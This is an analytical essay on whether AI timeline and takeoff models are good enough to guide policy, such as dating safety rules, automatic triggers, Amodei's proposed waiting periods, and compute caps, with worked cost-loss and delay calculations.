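Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's biological anchors model on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He accepts most of the criticisms of the model. It treats computing power as the only major obstacle, and he thinks developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way it assumes. It also leaves out some factors that would delay AI and others that would speed it up. Karnofsky still uses the model to judge which estimates are reasonable. He puts the chance of transformative AI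 by 2036 at 10% or more, and has little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 50%.

Later events support this use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model's forecast of AI arriving around the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but most of the assumptions its critics attacked have held up. Someone who planned for 2050 would probably have planned badly, but someone who learned from the model that fast progress was a serious possibility, when many people dismissed the idea, would have been well prepared for the years since.

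Hodges describes a stronger kind of argument that a bad model can support. RAND's models of aircraft repairs assumed that parts failed more predictably than they really did. If a flexible supply system did better even in those models, it should do better still in reality, where surprises are more common. This reasoning works only if the analyst knows which way the model is wrong. A timeline model that was known to give dates that are too late, but still gave an early one, would be a powerful answer to a sceptic. But the AI Futures Model has known omissions that would shift its date in both directions, such as AI-aided chip design, which would make it earlier, and data shortages, which would make it later, so it can't support this argument.

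The models are adequate for showing that fast change deserves attention, but not for showing that it will happen. Someone who assumes a slow takeoff has to reject particular inputs, and can be asked which ones and why. In Tadepalli's analysis, the ratio for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a sceptic can fairly choose a value below 1 but cannot claim that the published evidence rules out a higher one. Hodges warns that a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth", and that any real support has to come from elsewhere. Some outside support exists, since METR found that Anthropic's research had already accelerated.

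### When a possibility is enough to act on

A sceptic may reply that too many scenarios are possible for possibility alone to guide policy. A pandemic, a solar storm and a stock market crash are also possible, and an office cannot prepare fully for everything. Even Katzav's stricter standard, which accepts a scenario only if nobody has good reason to rule it out, would admit far more scenarios than any budget could cover.

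This is a good objection to planning based on possibilities alone, but the cost-loss rule requires only a defensible lower limit on the probability. Suppose a preparation would be complete by 2036 and would avoid a loss of 100. On Karnofsky's limits of 10% and 50%, the office should prepare if the cost is below 10 and should not if it is above 50. It needs a better forecast only if the cost falls between those figures. The same calculation helps it choose among dangers. A preparation that costs 2 and would avoid a loss of 100 is worth paying for if the event has at least a 10% chance, but not if it has a 1% chance.

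The lower limit is itself a judgement. Karnofsky reached 10% by weighing the model against everything it left out, and a critic who thinks 1% is more reasonable would make the opposite choice if the threshold were 2%. But they would only need to settle whether the probability is above 2%, which is easier than settling the year.

### Whether unequal costs can justify any spending

People often argue for preparing early because too little preparation would do far more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending". The spending is judged against the average loss, which is the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the possible loss is a million and its probability is one in a thousand, the average loss is 1,000. Assuming a worse disaster at the same probability raises that figure and so justifies a bigger budget.

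Part of the answer is to count only the loss that each additional expense would avoid. At a probability of 20%, spending 2 to avoid a loss of 100 saves 20 on average. If spending another 10 would avoid only a further 40, it saves 8 on average, which is less than it costs. An official who asks for the larger budget has to show what the extra money would prevent, not just how large the disaster would be.

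Acting on warnings about rare events also has a price, even when the losses are very unequal. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, studied a warning system for repeated hazards. Let r be the cost-loss ratio and s the share of occasions on which the event happens. Acting on the warnings costs less on average than never acting only if

H / F > [ r / (1 − r) ] × [ (1 − s) / s ]

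where H is the chance of a warning when the event is coming and F is the chance of one when it is not. With r at one tenth and s at one in thirty, warnings have to be about three times as likely before a real event as at other times. If the event happens once in a thousand occasions, they have to be 111 times as likely. Precaution against very rare disasters therefore needs very good evidence, or very cheap measures.

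Stephenson's results also give some support to the argument from unequal costs. In the example with s at one in thirty, a false alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, while a rate of 23% was best for users who mainly wanted to avoid unusually large total losses. Greater caution can be reasonable for those users, though still far short of acting every time. The calculation assumes repeated, independent events with a known frequency. The arrival of SAR is not such an event, so the calculation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't supply a threshold for AI policy.

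Precautions may also do harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research that nobody will know was abandoned. C should include these harms, which are easy to overlook because they are spread out and come later. They are close to zero for a planning exercise but could be very large for strict limits on developing AI. A timeline model doesn't help officials estimate them, because it includes neither the cost of a policy nor the loss the policy would avoid.

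## Policy uses that need a date, a probability or an effect

A contingency plan can be worth having even if the forecast date is wrong. But a law has to take effect on a particular day, and a negotiator who offers to limit computing power wants to know how much the limit would delay AI development. In the last two cases, an error of a few months can change the decision.

### Fixing the date of a rule

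Suppose a legislature wants a costly safety rule to take effect six months before an Automated Coder (AC) arrives. If the rule starts a year too late, the AC will already have been around for six months, and if it starts a year too early, companies spend that year complying with a rule that protects nobody yet. The legislature needs an arrival date that is accurate to within about six months, and needs it early enough to pass the law.

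In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for AC.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A legislature that wanted a 90% chance of meeting its six-month target would have had to start the rule by July 2026, a month before the forecasts came out, on Kokotajlo's or Halstead's figures, and by December on Lifland's. So a cautious legislature learns only that it should start at once. One that aimed for the median would miss its target half the time, and its starting date would vary by 26 months depending on which forecaster it used.

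Choosing the date on which a rule lapses is no easier. If a rule expired in January 2030, Lifland's August forecast would give an even chance that it lapsed before AC arrived. For a 90% chance under that forecast that the rule would still be in force when AC arrived, it would have to last until October 2070. The legislature can avoid the problem by making the date a deadline for voting on renewal, so that a badly chosen date leads only to an unnecessary debate.

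The models are not adequate for setting the date when a rule starts or automatically ends. They might become adequate if updates moved the median forecast by no more than a few months, although a steady forecast can still be wrong. The legislature could also reduce the accuracy it needs by passing the rule now and letting a regulator bring it into force at a month's notice. It would then need forecasts only a few months ahead, and forecasters can build up a track record at that range.

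### Reading a conditional forecast as a plain one

Since August, AI Futures Project's forecasters have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group explained that this was more informative than trying to allow for the likelihood of various slowdowns. That is fair, since its forecasters know more about AI than about politics, and a government considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one.

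But the condition is easily lost. Lifland and colleagues headed their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" comes later, in brackets. In the same update they gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, would arrive before 2028. Anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the missing possibility back:

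P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if none) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowed)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown, and a 5% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 if one happens. The range of 35 to 65%, which assumes no slowdown, then falls to 26 to 47%. A labour ministry preparing for whatever happens should use the lower range. A government deciding whether to slow AI down should use the higher one, because the lower one already includes the chance of a slowdown.

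Confusing the two ranges can do harm in two ways. An official who believes that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive in 2027 whatever anyone does has little reason to support limits on AI. If governments do impose limits and SAR fails to appear, opponents can cite the missed date as proof that the forecasters exaggerated. The forecasters could make both mistakes less likely by also publishing an unconditional forecast and separately stating their estimate of the chance of a slowdown.

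### Automatic triggers

A legislature that cannot name a date can instead tie a rule to an event, such as AI reaching a measured level of ability. The measurement then has to be accurate enough for the rule to take effect at about the right time, and the event has to indicate what the legislature thought it would.

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers, but only for reassessing a policy. For example, plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late should be revised if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means when AI crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations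 and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and none of these milestones changed policy dramatically on its own.

This record could also support the opposite conclusion. If officials who were free to respond did nothing, a legislature may want a rule that doesn't wait for them. RAND's interpretation seems better for the examinations, since a strict rule triggered by AI passing a bar exam would probably have taken effect far too early. It is less convincing for the automation of AI research, where officials might have little time to reassess.

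Both of RAND's example triggers would be hard to apply automatically today. The first involves a project of two working weeks, which takes a person about 80 hours, but METR has warned that its time horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. For the second, someone has to decide which tasks count as AI research and when AI has "substantially" automated one, and the people best placed to decide this are employees of the companies the rule would bind.

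If the measured quantity grows exponentially, an error in measuring it shifts the trigger by

timing error = doubling time × log2(error factor)

If a trigger depends on a quantity that doubles every 4.5 months, and that quantity is measured to within a factor of two, the trigger goes off at most 4.5 months early or late. This is much more precise than a forecast date. The speed of AI research is harder to measure. METR's range for it is 1.3 to 3 times Anthropic's earlier rate, so the excess over 1 is between 0.3 and 2, and the top of the range is 2.7 doublings above the bottom. If the excess doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, the two ends are almost fourteen months apart.

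Companies would also have a reason to influence the reading. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. Unlike Meta, a company that faces new rules above some threshold would want a low score.

Timeline models could help to choose the threshold, but their record on this is poor. The August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November, so a regulator who relied on it to set a trigger at that level would have expected a long wait. METR estimated that AI had reached that level within three months, but on a more sceptical reading it had not. The regulator would therefore have faced the kind of dispute that RAND describes.

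The models are adequate for choosing what should prompt a review, but not for setting a threshold that triggers a policy without one. A legislature worried about inaction could adopt a default response that takes effect after, say, 30 days unless officials publish reasons for setting it aside. Fully automatic triggers would become more reasonable if independent evaluators with access to the companies repeatedly measured the same quantity and got similar results, and if AI crossed several lower thresholds with roughly the consequences the models implied.

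Different policies also depend on different events. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond when a company's AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the company has not released the AI. They would wait for observed job losses before helping workers, but warn that a government needs years to build the insurance and retraining systems that deliver this help.

### How long to wait before using a new model

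Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a rule that would set a waiting period in days. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on reducing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

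*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei observes that companies have used AI to improve AI for years in mundane ways, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a principled line between the two, and elsewhere compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. These are reasons for a wait, but they do not explain why it should last 60 days rather than 30 or 200.

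The right length depends on what the wait is for. If it is meant to let evaluators examine the new model, the relevant evidence is how long they take and when they stop finding serious problems, and a takeoff model includes neither. METR's review of Anthropic took 78 days, which is within Amodei's range, but METR was studying how fast the company was progressing rather than whether one model was safe.

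If the purpose is to slow the feedback loop, a takeoff model can help, because the delay is not simply the length of the wait. The company carries on research with its previous model in the meantime. Roughly,

delay per new model = w × (1 − s)

where w is the length of the wait and s is the speed of research with the old model as a fraction of its speed with the new one. The 1.8-fold speedup from a newer Claude model in METR's pilot study suggests a value for s. If software progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model, then s is 1/1.8^0.55, or about 0.72. Each 60-day wait would then cost about 17 days. The pilot covered a single task, and the formula ignores the way a delay to one model postpones the next, so the true figure could be quite different.

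Two groups have simulated the whole process with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Lifland estimated the delay to SAR and TED-AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Length of the wait | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
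| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because the lost time adds up over several generations of models. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he assumed "generously" that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

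Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's hope that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. The simulated figures are accurate enough to judge whether a 60-day wait would do that. The true delay would have to be almost three times the simulated one for the wait to add even one year. At the simulated rate of 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a year's delay would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably more, because the rate seems to fall as the wait gets longer (it is 2.6 for a 14-day wait).

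The model is much less useful for choosing between 60 days and 90. The simulated difference is small compared with the uncertainty, and the model leaves out the downsides of waiting and anything evaluators might learn during that time. The two groups' agreement adds little support, because both used the same model.

Anthropic, which has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, could provide better evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time. If Anthropic recorded how much more slowly its researchers worked with the older model during the wait, it would measure s directly. If it also published what its evaluators found each day, a regulator could see whether they were still finding problems at the end.

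### Predicting what a policy would do

The AI Futures Project has also simulated policies that limit computing power, for a plan of its own. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in their announcement that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

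To simulate a limit on computing power, an analyst uses the version of the AI Futures Model that includes the training of each new system. The analyst runs it once without the limit and once with it, then subtracts one arrival date from the other.

The limit slows software progress because researchers can run fewer experiments, and it makes each training run longer or smaller. A run that needs 100 units of computing power takes two months at 50 units a month and ten months at 10. The company's AI researchers are therefore weaker than they would have been, which slows software progress further.

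Such simulations can show that a long postponement has less effect than it seems to. Anthropic has also put off a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks, which sounds like a bigger sacrifice than a 14-day wait. Lifland's simulation estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

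*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger limit. Companies would report how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the reports, and companies would then move computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

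In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a general objection to predictions of this kind. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some thought a government could accept more inflation to create jobs. Lucas argued that the relation depended on what firms and workers expected. If a government tried to exploit it, people would come to expect the inflation and the relation would break down. More generally, a relation fitted to past behaviour may fail once a policy gives people reason to behave differently.

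This applies to the effect of computing power on research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, and a 15% cap would cut that by more than three quarters. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on research compute, and labour held fixed, software progress would slow to 52% of its former speed, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. But the exponent describes companies that could buy and use computing power freely. Under a cap, they would look for ideas that need fewer experiments. If that lowered the exponent to 0.3, a year's progress would take about 18 and a half months, a delay of six and a half months instead of eleven.

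Companies that knew the cap would start in January could also bring their most demanding experiments forward to the autumn. They could buy more computing power overall, since the cap limits a share, not an amount. At Kwa's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the capped 15% would equal the old 64% after about eighteen months. Growth might speed up if using the freed computing power to serve customers raised the company's revenue.

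Foreign companies may change their behaviour as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic limits would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That may be right at first, but Chinese companies have trailed by about seven months while they could learn from faster rivals, and they might invest more in original research if those rivals slowed down.

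Lucas's objection affects some parts of the model more than others. The length of a training run depends mostly on the chips available and the size of the run, and a new law doesn't change that relationship. The immediate effect of a limit should therefore be easier to predict than its effect two years later, when companies have had time to adapt. Plan A is the hardest case because it lasts for more than a decade and makes research public, whereas the AI Futures Model represents a single leading company improving its software with its own staff and computing power.

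The model can probably rank variants of one policy, for instance by showing that a 60-day wait delays AI more than a 14-day one. Comparing a wait with a cap is harder, because a wait weakens AI labour while a cap removes computing power, and nobody is sure how much each contributes to progress. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. They would ideally combine the two, so that the cap slows progress at once and the wait has a more lasting effect.

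Delay may also be the wrong thing for policymakers to predict. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, AI reaches each level of ability on the same date as before, but the risk of catastrophe falls. When the extra safety research is concentrated early on, a 75% risk falls to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

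That result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The disagreement is probably about how much safety research reduces the risk, which can't be determined from either model. Gan also assumes the starting risk. Still, a policymaker who saw only the simulated delays would not learn that delay matters so little under another way of modelling the problem.

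The models are adequate for comparing close variants of a policy and for showing that some proposals fall far short of their aims, but not for predicting the delay from a cap to within a few months, or the course of Plan A at all. Larsen and Dean's audited reports could help if companies began publishing them before any cap took effect, because analysts could then forecast how each company would reallocate its computing power under the cap and compare the forecast with the next reports.

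### Whether a poor model beats judgement alone

The best defence of using the models anyway is that somebody has to choose how long to wait, and without a model they would rely on a hunch whose steps nobody can inspect. Amodei's essay appeared on November 30, Lifland published simulated delays the next day, and Gould and Bostock followed a day later. Anyone who disagrees with them can say which assumption is wrong and change it.

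Judgement also has a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which expert forecasts looked no different from non-expert forecasts or from past failed predictions. They note that changing the wording of a survey question can move the median answer by decades.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day waiting period plainly inadequate. Häggström makes the optimistic assumption that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days if research stopped completely during each one. Gould and Bostock's simulation lets research continue and gives a delay of 37 days. The simulation mostly strengthened a conclusion that Häggström had reached without it.

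An explicit model can also do harm that a hunch would not. A delay of "126 days" looks like a measurement, so an official may give it more weight than its assumptions justify and leave less room for error than they would with a figure they knew was a guess.

The forecasters' own experience doesn't settle whether the model or judgement does better, because it compares forecasts with a forecaster's latest opinion, which keeps changing. Their first model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than AC. Lifland felt that the model had probably missed something, so he moved the date to 2030. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he expected SAR, an even more advanced milestone, in 2027, which makes the model's original date look better.

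Forecasting tournaments could provide a real test. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent ones on milestones 6 to 24 months away, and point out that a tournament run for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015 identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. To test the AI models, organisers could randomly give some forecasters a model's output and withhold it from others. They could then compare both groups with the unadjusted model and with a simple trend line. A common way to mark each answer is the Brier score,

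score = (p − o)^2

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AI really was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the August model's 4% scores 0.92, and a forecaster who had said 30% scores 0.49. If the true speedup was lower, the model scores almost zero and the forecaster 0.09.

One question therefore provides very little evidence, and thirty questions about the same six months may not provide much more, because a single surprise in the speed of AI research could affect most of the answers. The organisers would need several rounds. They would also need strong opponents for the model, since a model that beats the average expert may still lose to the best forecasters. In a tournament on AI test results that began in 2021, both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on a set of mathematics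 problems, but a crowd forecast and the organiser's own predictions were much better calibrated. Success on questions a year ahead would also be only weak evidence about takeoff.

Tests of policy effects need more care. Organisers could ask for the chance of SAR by 2028 if governments cap computing power, and again if they do not, but only one of the two will happen. The answers may also mislead, because governments are more likely to impose a cap when AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters could therefore correctly give SAR a higher chance with the cap, even though the cap slows it down. It would be better to ask about an effect that people can measure soon after a policy begins, such as how much Anthropic's 14-day wait slows its researchers. Modellers and unaided forecasters could each write down a number before Anthropic reports one.
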